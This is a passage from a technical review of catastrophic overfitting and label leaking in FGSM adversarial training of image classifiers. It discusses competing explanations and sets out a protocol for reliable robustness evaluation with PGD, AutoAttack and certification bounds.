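Catastrophic overfitting can occur without adversarial accuracy exceeding clean accuracy. Pan counts a collapse when PGD accuracy drops by more than 30 percentage points in one epoch and stays below 10% for the next three, while FGSM accuracy stays above 30%. A network whose PGD accuracy fell from 45% to 2% in one epoch and stayed there would meet this criterion even if it scored 80% on clean images and 60% under FGSM. Because its FGSM accuracy would be below its clean accuracy, the aggregate scores would show no sign of label leaking.

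Some collapsed networks probably score lower under FGSM than on clean images. According to *SORA*, accuracy under FGSM only sometimes exceeds clean accuracy after a collapse. Pan describes one collapsed network with 74.0% accuracy under FGSM. Two other collapsed networks from the same study scored over 92% on clean images, and if the first network's clean accuracy was similar, the attack lowered its score.

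The definitions also allow label leaking without a collapse. A network that leaks labels may never have been robust, and a single measurement can't show whether it was robust earlier in training. The ImageNet network of Kurakin and colleagues clearly leaked labels, but they published no record of its accuracy under a multi-step attack during training. A network could also leak some labels and remain fairly robust, if FGSM corrected many of its mistakes while most of its correct answers withstood PGD. No network described so far has done this. The FGSM-trained networks of Mądry and colleagues, and both of the leaking networks in *Bilateral Adversarial Training*, scored 0.0% under multi-step attacks.

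### When the loss stops being linear

FGSM becomes a worse substitute for PGD as the loss curves more within the budget. *SORA* credits Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) with a training method based on this idea, which keeps the gradients at different points within the budget aligned. A ResNet-18 trained this way scored 48.0% under AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks, in the benchmark results that Pan reproduces. Keeping the loss close to linear therefore seems enough to prevent the collapse, at least on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

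*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) describes the same change as gradient masking, which the network learns because it defeats FGSM.

*SORA* shows how the loss curves along the FGSM direction. The researchers measured the accuracy of a collapsed network, trained at 8/255, after forward and backward steps of different sizes. Accuracy was low after a forward step of 2/255 but high after one of 6/255. After backward steps, it was high at 2/255 and low at 6/255. The network had learned to resist steps of roughly the size it saw in training, which the researchers call "epsilon overfitting".

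The invented score from the earlier recognition example, $s(u) = 0.2 + u - 2u^3$, follows the same pattern. It falls to −0.02 after a quarter of the FGSM step and recovers to 0.29 after three quarters. In the opposite direction, it rises to 0.42 and then drops to 0.11. Masking alone doesn't predict the low accuracy after a large backward step. When the example includes masking but not recognition, the score at that last point is 0.53. A network that uses the FGSM pattern as evidence for a class might well use the reversed pattern as evidence against it.

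A single step can also fail for reasons other than a misleading direction. In *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025) studied attacks that may change only a limited number of pixels. They attribute catastrophic overfitting in that setting to single-step attacks choosing the wrong pixels. They also found that the loss surface is more uneven than for attacks that limit the size of the changes.

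### Adversarial examples that lower the loss

In *Eliminating Catastrophic Overfitting Via Abnormal Adversarial Examples Regularization*, Lin, Yu and Liu studied abnormal adversarial examples, which are training examples whose loss is lower after the attack than before, although the attack should have raised it. A loss that rises and then falls along the FGSM step, as described earlier, produces such examples.

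Abnormal examples are closely related to label leaking. For adversarial accuracy to exceed clean accuracy, the attack must correct more predictions than it spoils. With two classes, every correction lowers the loss, so every corrected image is an abnormal example. With more classes, there are occasional exceptions. But not every abnormal example is a corrected image, because an attack can also make a network more confident in an answer that was already right. Abnormal examples can therefore become common without adversarial accuracy exceeding clean accuracy.

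*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (Lin, 2025) describes a feedback loop in which a slightly distorted decision boundary produces a few abnormal examples, training on them distorts the boundary further, and the next round of attacks produces more abnormal examples. In one experiment at 16/255, a network trained with FGSM and a random start collapsed in epoch 9. Lin reports that suppressing abnormal examples during training can prevent the collapse.

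*Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) reports a similar problem called "label flipping", in which adversarial examples lose much of their effect. Label flipping was strongly connected with adversarial examples made from images that the network had misclassified before the attack, which are the only images on which an attack can raise accuracy.

### Concentrated gradients

Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, start from the observation that catastrophic overfitting is common when the budget limits the change to each pixel but not when it limits the total length of the perturbation. They suggest that the cause is a gradient concentrated in a few pixels. FGSM changes every pixel by the same amount, so most of its perturbation then lies in pixels that hardly affect the loss.

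They measure concentration with a participation ratio, an estimate of how many entries of the gradient $g$ matter:

$$PR_1 = \left(\frac{\lVert g \rVert_1}{\lVert g \rVert_2}\right)^2, \qquad \cos\theta = \sqrt{\frac{PR_1}{d}}$$

Here $\lVert g \rVert_2$ is the ordinary length of the gradient, $d$ is the number of pixel values, and $\theta$ is the angle between the gradient and the FGSM perturbation. If all 3,072 entries of a CIFAR-10 gradient have the same size, the ratio is 3,072 and the angle is zero. If only 100 entries are non-zero, all of the same size, the ratio is 100 and the angle is about 80 degrees.

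In their CIFAR-10 training run, the participation ratio dropped sharply when the collapse began. The entropy gap, a second measure of how unevenly the gradient is spread, also dropped. This is puzzling because the entropy gap is zero for a perfectly even gradient and should grow as the gradient becomes more concentrated. The two measures evidently respond to different features of the gradient, and only the participation ratio clearly supports the explanation.

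To test whether concentration causes the collapse rather than just coinciding with it, Mehouachi and Jabari also changed the attack. They replaced the limit on each pixel with a limit on the perturbation's $\ell_p$ norm, $(\sum_i |\delta_i|^p)^{1/p}$, which equals the Euclidean length at $p = 2$ and approaches the largest change to any single pixel as $p$ grows. Networks trained with low values of $p$ did not collapse but were less robust, while those trained with $p$ at 32 and above eventually collapsed.

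However, lowering $p$ also weakens the attack. By the researchers' formula, at the same nominal budget, a perturbation is at most 61% as long as an FGSM perturbation when $p = 16$, and at most 13% as long when $p = 4$. In their initial comparison, the perturbations with a limit on total length were about 14 times shorter than the FGSM perturbations. Small budgets also make a collapse less likely, so the experiments don't separate the effect of a perturbation's shape from the effect of its size. A fair comparison would give both attacks perturbations of equal length.

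Their ImageNet results confirm how much the perturbation budget matters. A pretrained ResNet-50 that they fine-tuned with FGSM scored 25.9% under 50-step PGD at a budget of 4/255 but only 0.08% at 6/255. Clean accuracy was almost the same at both budgets, about 48.5%.

### Drifting parameters

Pan's explanation concerns the network's parameters. Along with each checkpoint, Pan saved a running average of the parameters over recent training, which stayed robust while the current parameters collapsed. Pan then mixed the two in different proportions,

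$$\theta(\alpha) = \bar{\theta} + \alpha(\theta - \bar{\theta})$$

where $\bar{\theta}$ is the average, and measured the training loss and the robustness of each mixture, recomputing the attack every time. For checkpoints saved after the collapse, moving from the average ($\alpha = 0$) to the current parameters ($\alpha = 1$) destroyed 69% to 77% of the robustness. The training loss never varied by more than 7.5% along the way and was no lower at the end.

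Pan concluded that the training loss barely changes when a network loses its robustness. Training therefore doesn't push the parameters back towards robustness, and random variation between batches can move them away from it. If this is right, the collapse isn't caused by a drop in loss. That conflicts with any account in which the network collapses because it benefits from reading the label.

The experiment doesn't rule out such a gain, for two reasons. Averaged parameters often have a lower loss than the parameters that went into the average, so comparing the two may hide an improvement over the course of training. Pan also trained with label smoothing, which moves some of the one-hot label's probability to the other classes. Smoothed labels penalise certainty, so a network gains less by becoming certain of the label.

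The results of Pan's proposed remedy also count against purely random drift. The remedy resets the parameters to their average when robustness falls. It worked for a more elaborate training method but not for plain FGSM training, where, Pan explains, the parameters drift persistently in one direction and pull the average with them. Something in plain FGSM training therefore pushes the network towards the collapse, and a readable label is one possible cause.

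### Does label information cause the collapse?

The most direct way to test whether label leaking and catastrophic overfitting are linked is to change the label used in the attack. *Bilateral Adversarial Training* offers a rough version of this test with its wide ResNets. Training with the least-likely-class step left one network with no robustness to a seven-step attack, while training with FGSM and a random start left another fairly robust. Access to the true label is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a complete loss of robustness. But the least-likely-class step can still reveal the network's own prediction, and the final scores don't show when the first network lost its robustness.

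*Mitigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training via Label Information Elimination* more deliberately tests the hypothesis that networks collapse because they exploit label information in single-step perturbations. The researchers first checked whether this information is specific to one image or carries over to others. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 using FGSM without a random start, with five random seeds at each perturbation budget. They then computed the FGSM pattern for each class on a single image, such as a uniform grey square, and added it to other images.

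A grey square is a useful control because it contains no object, so any information about the class must come from the label and the network.

The table gives two averages over the seeds, which appear to be how often the added pattern made its label more likely and how often the network then predicted that label. A pattern without usable label information would score about 50% on the first and 10% on the second.

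| Image used to compute the pattern | Label more likely, 8/255 | Label predicted, 8/255 | Label more likely, 16/255 | Label predicted, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, value 0 | 49.9% | 10.1% | 42.2% | 20.3% |
| Uniform grey, value 0.5 | 53.5% | 10.5% | 81.8% | 44.5% |
| Average training image | 53.8% | 10.6% | 81.4% | 45.5% |
| Random noise | 48.7% | 9.9% | 50.7% | 11.1% |
| One test image | 51.2% | 10.1% | 73.1% | 26.1% |

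At the larger budget, the networks had clearly learned patterns that work across images. FGSM computes these patterns to make a label less likely, but the grey-square patterns made it more likely about 80% of the time. The results varied widely between seeds, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points for that figure and 27 for the share of labels predicted.

At 8/255, the patterns had almost no effect. The 53.5% for the grey square is within two standard errors of 50%, and the other figures are also near chance. FGSM-trained networks collapse at this budget too, so collapse can't require a label code shared across images. A code specific to each image might still matter, and He and colleagues attribute the collapse to networks learning the information in single-step perturbations.

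The researchers then tried to remove the shared pattern during training. Their method, label information elimination training or LIET, works as follows.

1. Compute an FGSM pattern for each class from the grey square, and update the patterns every few batches.
2. For each training image, add the pattern for its true label or subtract it, choosing at random. Replace a random share of the pattern's entries with noise.
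3. Compute the FGSM perturbation at this shifted image.
4. Apply the perturbation to the original image and train on the result.
5. Add a loss term that keeps the predictions for the clean and the altered image similar.

The invented score with recognition shows how the shift can help. FGSM from the original image moves it to $u = -1$, where the score is 1.2 and the network is confidently right. At both $u = -1$ and $u = 1$, the slope has the opposite sign from the slope at the original image. An attack that computes its gradient at either point therefore moves the original image to $u = 1$, where the score is −0.8 and the network is wrong. The shift helps a single-step attack in the same way that recomputing the gradient helps PGD. With a linear score, the shift would change nothing, because the gradient is the same everywhere, and the perturbation would still reveal the label. So LIET makes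 the attack work again once the network has begun to exploit the pattern, but it doesn't hide the label in general.

LIET prevented the collapse. On CIFAR-10, models trained with it averaged 50.0% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 and 25.2% at 16/255, compared with 0.0% for plain FGSM training at both budgets.

This success is only weak evidence for the hypothesis, because LIET changes several things at once. The extra loss term smooths the network's response to perturbations, which could prevent a collapse by itself. The researchers also smoothed the labels and averaged the parameters. Their ablation studies support the method's effectiveness, but a component can improve robustness in ways other than removing label information.

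Noise that contains no label information works almost as well. In the same comparison, N-FGSM, which adds strong random noise before the FGSM step, reached 48.0% and 22.5%. The researchers suggest that label information may explain why such starting points help, but random noise hardly moves an image along a class pattern. With 3,072 pixel values, uniform noise within the budget typically moves an image along any fixed pattern of signs by about 1% of a full FGSM step. Noise must therefore help mostly in some other way, perhaps by changing which units are active when the attack computes its gradient.

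A cleaner test would keep every part of LIET but shuffle the patterns among the classes, so that a dog might receive the pattern for "ship". The images would change by the same amount as before, and the loss terms would stay the same. If the network stayed robust, its robustness would not depend on the label in the pattern.

### Causes and symptoms

The order of events helps somewhat to separate causes from symptoms. In Pan's three runs, the cosine similarity between the training attack and PGD fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches before robustness collapsed. In a run that *SORA* tracked by batch, the gradients before and after the attack began to diverge at batch 3,775. Accuracy under FGSM and PGD visibly separated only around batch 3,825, and the share of abnormal examples also changed later than the gradients. The loss apparently becomes more curved first, and the abnormal examples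 follow. They may still speed up the collapse through the feedback loop that Lin describes.

Label information seems to build up over a longer period. In the LIET experiments, the patterns' effect on other images grew gradually early in training, then jumped when accuracy under PGD fell. Because the jump coincides with the collapse, it could be a cause or a result. The early growth fits a causal role better, but similar growth might also occur in runs that never collapse.

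Most of these explanations are compatible. A curved loss, a masked gradient and abnormal adversarial examples describe the same change in the loss surface at different levels of detail. A network with such a surface can infer the label from the adversarial perturbation. Gradient concentration might cause the curvature or only be another sign of it, and the evidence linking it to catastrophic overfitting is still mostly correlational.

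Aligning gradients, suppressing abnormal examples, changing the norm and removing label patterns all prevent catastrophic overfitting in some settings. Each would probably also keep the loss smoother or the attack stronger, so their success doesn't show which explanation is right.

The main disagreement is over whether the collapse lowers the training loss. The degenerate minimum discussed earlier implies that it does, as does Lin's view that networks rely on "pseudo-robust shortcuts". Pan's drift explanation implies that it does not. The FGSM-trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues ended with a training loss about a hundredth of the PGD-trained network's, so the benefit was large by the end of training, but it may have been small or absent at the moment of collapse. Repeating Pan's measurement without label smoothing, and mixing a checkpoint from just before the collapse with one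 from just after it, would show whether the loss falls at that moment.

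## How does label leaking distort robustness results, and how can tests be corrected?

Label leaking can make a robustness score too high, cause a weak defence to rank above a stronger one, and make large perturbations look less harmful than small ones. Capping the score at clean accuracy removes only the most obvious error. A reliable test also needs attacks that still work when single-step attacks fail.

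### Inflated scores, wrong rankings and false trends

All three distortions appear in the CIFAR-10 results that Song, Nowozin and colleagues reported in *PixelDefend* (2017). They trained one ResNet on FGSM examples and another on examples from the basic iterative method, which is PGD without a random start. They tested both networks with five attacks, including FGSM, the iterative method and random noise. Budgets are on the 0 to 255 scale.

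| Training examples | Score | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | under FGSM | 91% | 88% | 91% | 91% |
| FGSM | lowest of the five attacks | 91% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Iterative | under FGSM | 87% | 80% | 52% | 34% |
| Iterative | lowest of the five attacks | 87% | 74% | 32% | 6% |

The FGSM-trained network looks 39 percentage points better than the other network under FGSM at a budget of 8, but it is 32 points worse when the two are compared by their lowest scores. Between budgets of 2 and 8, its accuracy under FGSM rises while its lowest score falls from 20% to 0%.

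To the nearest percent, the FGSM-trained network never scored higher under attack than on clean images, so its overall scores show no sign of label leaking. Song and colleagues didn't test whether labels had leaked, and gradient masking alone could produce these figures. An inflated score can therefore look plausible when it doesn't exceed the accuracy on clean images.

On Fashion MNIST, a set of small clothing images, the two training methods' scores were closer under FGSM. At a budget of 25, the FGSM-trained network scored 85% and the other 79%, but their lowest scores were 0% and 63%, respectively.

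A model's lowest accuracy across several attacks can still greatly overstate its robustness. Song and colleagues reported that PixelDefend, which moves each image closer to the training data before classifying it, gave an otherwise undefended ResNet at least 46% accuracy under every attack they tested at a budget of 8. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) used an attack designed for PixelDefend to reduce its accuracy to 9% at about the same budget.

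*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, warns against testing only with the attack used in training, because a model can overfit to that attack. It also warns against using FGSM as the only test. The original label leaking experiment on ImageNet had both problems.

### Signs in a results table

Some patterns in a results table could not occur if the attack were perfect. In the table below, a white-box attack uses the tested model's own parameters, and a transferred attack uses perturbations computed on another model.

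| Pattern | What it proves | What it doesn't prove |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial accuracy is above clean accuracy | On some images, the attacker would have done better by changing nothing | That the label leaked |
| A single-step attack is stronger than a multi-step attack | The multi-step attack missed damaging perturbations | That the model is weak under a better attack |
| A transferred attack is stronger than a white-box attack | The white-box attack missed damaging perturbations | That the model has no robustness |
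| Accuracy rises with the budget | The attack at the larger budget missed perturbations that it was allowed to use | That the model was adversarially trained, or that the label leaked |

Adversarial accuracy above clean accuracy is conclusive evidence of label leaking only if both are measured on the same images. Some papers report clean accuracy on the whole test set and adversarial accuracy on a sample. With a sample of 1,000 images and an accuracy near 80%, the margin of error is about 2.5 points, so a small excess could be due to chance.

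Label leaking doesn't normally produce the second pattern. In a network that leaks labels, FGSM is usually much weaker than PGD, as expected. Carlini and colleagues recommend checking that iterative attacks beat single-step ones, but the FGSM-trained networks of Mądry and colleagues would pass easily, because this check detects faulty multi-step attacks. A very large gap in the expected direction is a better reason to suspect leaking or masking. No particular size of gap is decisive, though. The iteratively trained network in the table above lost 20 points between FGSM and the strongest attack at a budget of 8, yet it retained some robustness.

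The third pattern is strong evidence of gradient masking, because a white-box attacker could always use the transferred perturbations too. The same reasoning applies to gradient-free attacks, which search using only the model's outputs. But a model can show the pattern and still be fairly robust. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) tested a PGD-trained MNIST network from Mądry and colleagues. It scored 90.6% under each of two versions of PGD and 88.6% under a gradient-free attack. Combining these three attacks with a fourth lowered its score only to 88.5%.

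True robust accuracy cannot show the fourth pattern, because every perturbation allowed at a budget of 2 is also allowed at a budget of 8. Measured accuracy can show it even without adversarial training, as in the undefended ImageNet network discussed earlier, because a large single step can overshoot.

Testing with a very large budget is another check. At a budget of 0.5 on the 0 to 1 scale, an attacker can turn every image into the same grey square. The model assigns that square a single label, so its robust accuracy on ten equally common classes can't exceed 10%. If an attack with this budget leaves accuracy at 60%, the attack is failing.

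Athalye and colleagues listed the last three patterns in the table among five signs of masked gradients. The other two are that random sampling finds adversarial examples when gradient-based attacks don't, and that an attack without a budget fails on some images. They cautioned that these signs might not cover every case. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers nevertheless came to treat the list as a sufficient test. Because some models with masked gradients pass it, the absence of these signs is weak evidence of robustness, though finding one is still informative.

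### Measured robust accuracy

A tester can rule out impossible scores by counting an image as correct only if the model classifies it correctly every time. Let $A$ be the set of attacks, including one that leaves the image unchanged. For $N$ test images, the measured robust accuracy of a classifier $f$ is

$$\hat{R} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \min_{a \in A} \mathbf{1}\left[f(a(x_i, y_i)) = y_i\right]$$

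The term in brackets is 1 if the model is right about image $i$ after attack $a$, and 0 if it is wrong. The minimum is 1 only if the model is right under every attack in $A$. Because $A$ includes the unmodified image, $\hat{R}$ can't exceed clean accuracy. Adding another attack to $A$ can lower $\hat{R}$ but never raise it.

Another correction prevents the false trend of measured robust accuracy rising with the perturbation budget. When testing at a budget of 8, the tester should also include the perturbations found at smaller budgets, which are still allowed.

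Taking the worst result for each image across all attacks matters because different attacks often succeed on different images. For one network that Croce and Hein tested, accuracy was 29.7% and 29.1% under the two strongest attacks, but only 26.9% of images were still classified correctly under all four. Reporting the lowest accuracy under any single attack would have overstated the network's robustness by 2.2 points.

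Many papers report only an average for each attack. A reader can't recover the exact combined score from these averages but can bound it. If 60% of images survive one attack and 60% survive another, between 20% and 60% survive both. The lower figure assumes that the two attacks fool entirely different images.

Including clean errors removes the credit for images that the attack corrected, but it doesn't make a weak attack stronger. With FGSM as the only attack, the formula would lower the leaking ImageNet network's score from 88.7% to at most its clean accuracy of 76.6%, which may still be far above its true robustness. Only a better attack can find the images that FGSM failed to make the network misclassify.

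### The problem with attacking the predicted label

The predicted-label test that Kurakin and colleagues recommended has a flaw when the model's prediction is wrong, because the attack then pushes the image away from an incorrect class and may push it into the correct one.

Suppose a model classifies 800 of 1,000 images correctly. An attack on the predicted label makes the model misclassify 350 of those 800, but also makes it correctly classify 30 of the 200 it had gotten wrong.

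| Result | Unmodified | After the attack | Correct both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originally right | 800 | 450 | 450 |
| Originally wrong | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Total right | 800 (80%) | 480 (48%) | 450 (45%) |

The raw adversarial accuracy is 48%, but the measured robust accuracy is 45%. The 30 images that the attack corrected don't count, because the attacker could have left them unchanged. A reader can't detect the error from the raw figures, because 48% is well below the clean accuracy of 80%. Those two accuracies show only that the correct figure lies between 28% and 48%, because the attack could have corrected at most the 200 images that were misclassified before the attack.

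*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) describes the same flaw in DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly moves an image towards the nearest estimated decision boundary. The original version stops when the prediction changes, even if the new prediction is correct. The paper's version stops when the prediction differs from the true label, so it doesn't change images the model already misclassifies.

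Papers also define attack success differently, which can add to the confusion. Carlini and colleagues note that some papers count any changed prediction as a success. The 30 corrections would then count as successful attacks, although they raise the model's raw accuracy. Other papers report success only on images that the model originally classified correctly, which here gives 350 out of 800, or 44%. The remaining 56% is the share of originally correct answers that stayed correct, not the robust accuracy.

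Testers can avoid these problems by counting the 200 clean errors first and attacking only the other 800 images. On those 800, the predicted label is the true label, so both versions of the attack produce the same perturbations. But a multi-step attack must keep using the label predicted for the unmodified image. If it switched to the current prediction at every step, it could fool the model and then push the image back to the correct class.

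### What attack libraries do by default

Testers can make this mistake unintentionally by relying on a library's default settings. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) lists CleverHans and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox among the libraries that implement popular attacks. According to their documentation, FGSM and PGD in both libraries use the model's predictions when the user supplies no labels, in order to avoid label leaking. A tester who computes accuracy directly on the resulting images gets the raw score in the example above, which includes the corrected mistakes.

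Defaults can change between versions and differ between attacks, so supplying the true labels explicitly is safer. To check a library's default, a tester can run the same attack with and without the true labels on images that the model misclassifies, with any random start switched off. If the perturbations differ, the default isn't using the true labels. The check doesn't work on correctly classified images, because their true and predicted labels are the same.

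### Why true labels are safe in a stronger test

Using true labels doesn't contradict the 2016 advice, which was about choosing between single-step attacks. The danger there came from letting one unreliable step decide the score. Measured robust accuracy counts an image as correct only if the model correctly classifies the unmodified image and every altered version tested, so a label that helps the model on one altered image can't raise the score above the model's accuracy without an attack.

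A multi-step attack can also undo a step that helps the model, as discussed earlier, whereas a single-step attack gets no second chance.

Withholding the true label from the attacker would make little difference in this test. The test excludes images that the model misclassifies without any perturbation, so the model's prediction matches the true label on every remaining image. Robust accuracy also covers every allowed perturbation, however the attacker finds it, so there is no reason to withhold the label.

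The later guide by Carlini and colleagues recommends strong, optimisation-based attacks and suggests starting with PGD when the budget limits the change to each pixel. Its co-authors include Kurakin and Goodfellow, two of the three researchers who gave the 2016 advice.

### A test protocol

The following order counts the cheapest failures first and leaves fewer images for the slower attacks.

1. State the budget, its scale and how it limits the perturbation. Classify the unmodified test images and count every mistake as an error.
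2. Attack the remaining images with PGD, using their true labels.
3. Repeat the attack with more steps, several step sizes and at least ten random starts.
4. Repeat it with a margin loss in place of cross-entropy.
5. Try perturbations computed on other models.
6. Run at least one gradient-free attack.
7. Count an image as correct only if the model classified it correctly in every test, including the unmodified one.

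For step 3, Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps to see whether the attack finds more errors. At a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, they found that white-box attacks generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps of size 1/255. A few steps may not be enough, since the collapsed network that Pan studied still scored 86% under three-step PGD.

Adding steps doesn't correct a bad step size. Croce and Hein found that with a fixed step size, the loss usually stops rising after a few steps, even if higher losses exist. The large-step failures that He and colleagues observed in training are another reason to include small steps. For FGSM-trained networks, an extra check that takes little compute is to test points at a quarter, a half and three quarters of the FGSM step, where the loss may be higher than at the end.

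Step 4 deals with a weakness of cross-entropy. If the model is so confident that the computer rounds the true label's probability to 1 and the others to 0, the gradient is exactly zero and PGD can't update the input. FGSM-trained networks may be especially prone to this if they become very confident.

A margin loss compares class scores instead of probabilities. Croce and Hein proposed the difference of logits ratio, or DLR:

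$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{\max_{k \neq y} z_k - z_y}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Here $z_y$ is the score of the true class, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. The loss is positive only when the model is wrong. If the three highest scores are 10, 7 and 2 and the first belongs to the true class, the loss is $-3/8$. Multiplying all the scores by 100 makes the model far more confident and can reduce the cross-entropy gradient to zero, but it leaves the DLR loss at $-3/8$.

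In Croce and Hein's tests, the choice of loss made more difference than the choice of step sizes. Their adaptive version of PGD lowered average accuracy across 43 models to 54.0% with cross-entropy and 48.5% with DLR. The best fixed-step version lowered it to 54.8% with cross-entropy. On one CIFAR-10 model, the adaptive attack left accuracy at 79.7% with cross-entropy but 41.2% with a targeted form of DLR.

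Carlini and colleagues recommend using a source model in step 5 that is as similar as possible to the tested model, such as an undefended version trained on the same data. They also suggest trying a strong adversarially trained model. A second FGSM-trained network is a poor choice because its perturbations may be weak or may contain a pattern that the tested network recognises.

Gradient-free attacks avoid misleading gradients but often need many more queries to the model. Carlini and colleagues report that more than 100,000 is not unusual. As a simpler check, they suggest trying at least 10,000 random perturbations per image. If any of these cause errors that PGD missed, the PGD attack needs to be improved.

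No fixed list of tests covers every defence. Carlini and colleagues call their recommendations neither necessary nor sufficient, and urge testers to ask why the standard attacks might fail against a particular defence and then design an attack that avoids that failure.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Croce and Hein combined much of this procedure into AutoAttack, which requires no tuning. It runs four attacks:

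- An adaptive version of PGD with cross-entropy, which starts with large steps, halves them when progress stalls and continues from the best point found so far.
- The same method with the targeted DLR loss, aimed at each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that causes a mistake.
- Square Attack, a gradient-free random search with up to 5,000 queries per image.

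The first three of AutoAttack's four attacks take 100 steps per run. AutoAttack uses the true labels and counts an image as robust only if the model still classifies it correctly under all four attacks. It doesn't include transferred perturbations, so a tester has to add those separately.

Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to retest 49 deterministic models from published papers. Accuracy was lower than reported for all but one model, by more than 10 points for 13 models and by more than 30 points for eight. The exception scored 0.03 points above its reported accuracy, which came from an attack that used 180 restarts and much more computation. The overestimates had several causes, and Croce and Hein did not measure how many involved label leaking.

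Several of the corrected scores belong to methods discussed earlier. All the models below are CIFAR-10 networks tested at a budget of 8/255.

| Method | Reported accuracy | Adaptive PGD, cross-entropy | Adaptive PGD, targeted DLR | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training (Mądry and colleagues) | 47.0% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.0% |
| FGSM with random start (*Fast is better than free*) | 46.1% | 45.9% | 43.2% | 43.2% |
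| Feature scattering (Zhang and Wang) | 60.6% | 64.4% | 37.3% | 36.6% |
| *Bilateral Adversarial Training*, first network | 58.6% | 59.1% | 33.6% | 29.4% |
| *Bilateral Adversarial Training*, second network | 66.9% | 69.6% | 29.7% | 26.9% |

The last three networks had looked more robust than the PGD-trained one, but AutoAttack found all three less robust. It also reversed the order of the two networks from *Bilateral Adversarial Training*. Zhang and Wang had developed these methods partly to avoid label leaking, so addressing it in training doesn't guarantee an accurate robustness score. Even a 100-step attack using true labels gave inflated scores, and only a different loss or a different kind of attack revealed the inflation.

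Single-step training can still produce genuine robustness. The network trained using FGSM with a random start lost only 2.9 points when Croce and Hein retested it, about as much as the PGD-trained network did.

RobustBench publishes rankings of AutoAttack results, with budgets of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. It excludes models that make standard attacks unreliable by design, such as those with zero gradients, random components or an optimisation loop that runs during classification. An ordinary network trained with FGSM has none of these features, so its developers can use the same test.

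RobustBench also flags results that may be unreliable and lists the lower accuracy if another attack finds one. For the three highest-ranked CIFAR-10 models in 2021, the other attacks lowered the AutoAttack score by at most 0.06 points. *VanillaBench* (2026) describes RobustBench as the most widely used standardised benchmark for adversarial robustness. But Croce and Hein intended AutoAttack as a minimum test, and a defence designed with it in mind could still have weaknesses it doesn't find.

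### Counting leaked labels

Measured robust accuracy doesn't show whether label leaking caused an inflated score. For that, a tester needs to compare attacks that use different labels. Let $L$ be the number of leaked labels, as Kurakin and colleagues defined them for single images. Let $M$ be the number of images with the opposite result, which the model gets wrong under FGSM with the true label but right under an attack without it. The difference between the two adversarial accuracies is then

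$$\mathrm{Acc}_{\mathrm{true}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\mathrm{other}} = \frac{L - M}{N}$$

Many labels may therefore have leaked even when the accuracies are equal, if $L$ and $M$ are both large. $L$ is also hard to interpret without the same count on an undefended network.

A more specific diagnostic uses only the images that the model misclassifies without an attack, because their predicted and true labels always differ. The tester applies FGSM to each image twice, once with the true label and once with the predicted label, and counts how many images the model then classifies correctly in each case. The results below are invented and cover 200 misclassified images.

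| Network | Corrected by FGSM with the true label | Corrected by FGSM with the predicted label |
|---|---|---|
| The attack works normally | 2 | 30 |
| The network masks its gradient but doesn't recognise the label | 4 | 5 |
| The network recognises the label | 140 | 6 |

On an ordinary network, an attack that uses the predicted label should correct more mistakes than one that uses the true label, because it pushes the image away from the wrong answer. The order reverses on a network that has learned to predict the label used by the attack, because the true label leads it to the right answer and the predicted label leads it back to its original mistake. If a network masks its gradients but hasn't learned to recognize the label, neither attack should correct many mistakes.

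The comparison keeps the image, the network and the attack formula the same, so a large excess in the first column is good evidence that the network uses information about the label. It would be useful for networks such as the CIFAR-10 one that scored 97.9% under FGSM and 0.0% under a seven-step attack, where the overall scores only suggest recognition. It needs enough misclassified images to be reliable, which may be a problem on MNIST, where a good network gets fewer than 100 of 10,000 test images wrong. The random-label test that He and colleagues used can supplement it because it also works on correctly classified images.

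### Upper and lower bounds

Robust accuracy measured with attacks is an upper bound on true robust accuracy, however many attacks a tester runs. Only certification gives a lower bound, by proving that no perturbation within the budget can change the model's correct answer on a given image. Label leaking doesn't affect this bound because the proof covers every allowed perturbation, including any that contain the label.

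The upper bound from an attack and the lower bound from a certificate can be close. One MNIST network that Croce and Hein tested kept 93.96% accuracy under AutoAttack, and a certificate guaranteed at least 93.32%. The network's robust accuracy on those test images therefore lies between two figures only 0.64 points apart. Its developers had trained it specifically to make such certificates possible.

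For most networks, certification takes too much computation or gives a bound far below the true value, so RobustBench reports only upper bounds. Carlini and colleagues add that a certificate holds only for the images tested.

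## Which changes to training prevent the effect?

Several changes to training keep a network robust even though the attack still uses the true label. Each change removes or weakens a condition that the network needs in order to exploit its training attack.

| Condition | Remedy | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The attack never checks the effect of its step | Recompute the gradient | PGD training |
| The network's own parameters determine the perturbation | Use perturbations from other networks | Ensemble adversarial training |
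| The perturbation is predictable | Add noise | N-FGSM |
| The loss bends within the budget | Penalise the bending | GradAlign |
| The step has a fixed shape and size | Adapt the step | The $\ell_p$ step, SORA |

### Recomputing the gradient

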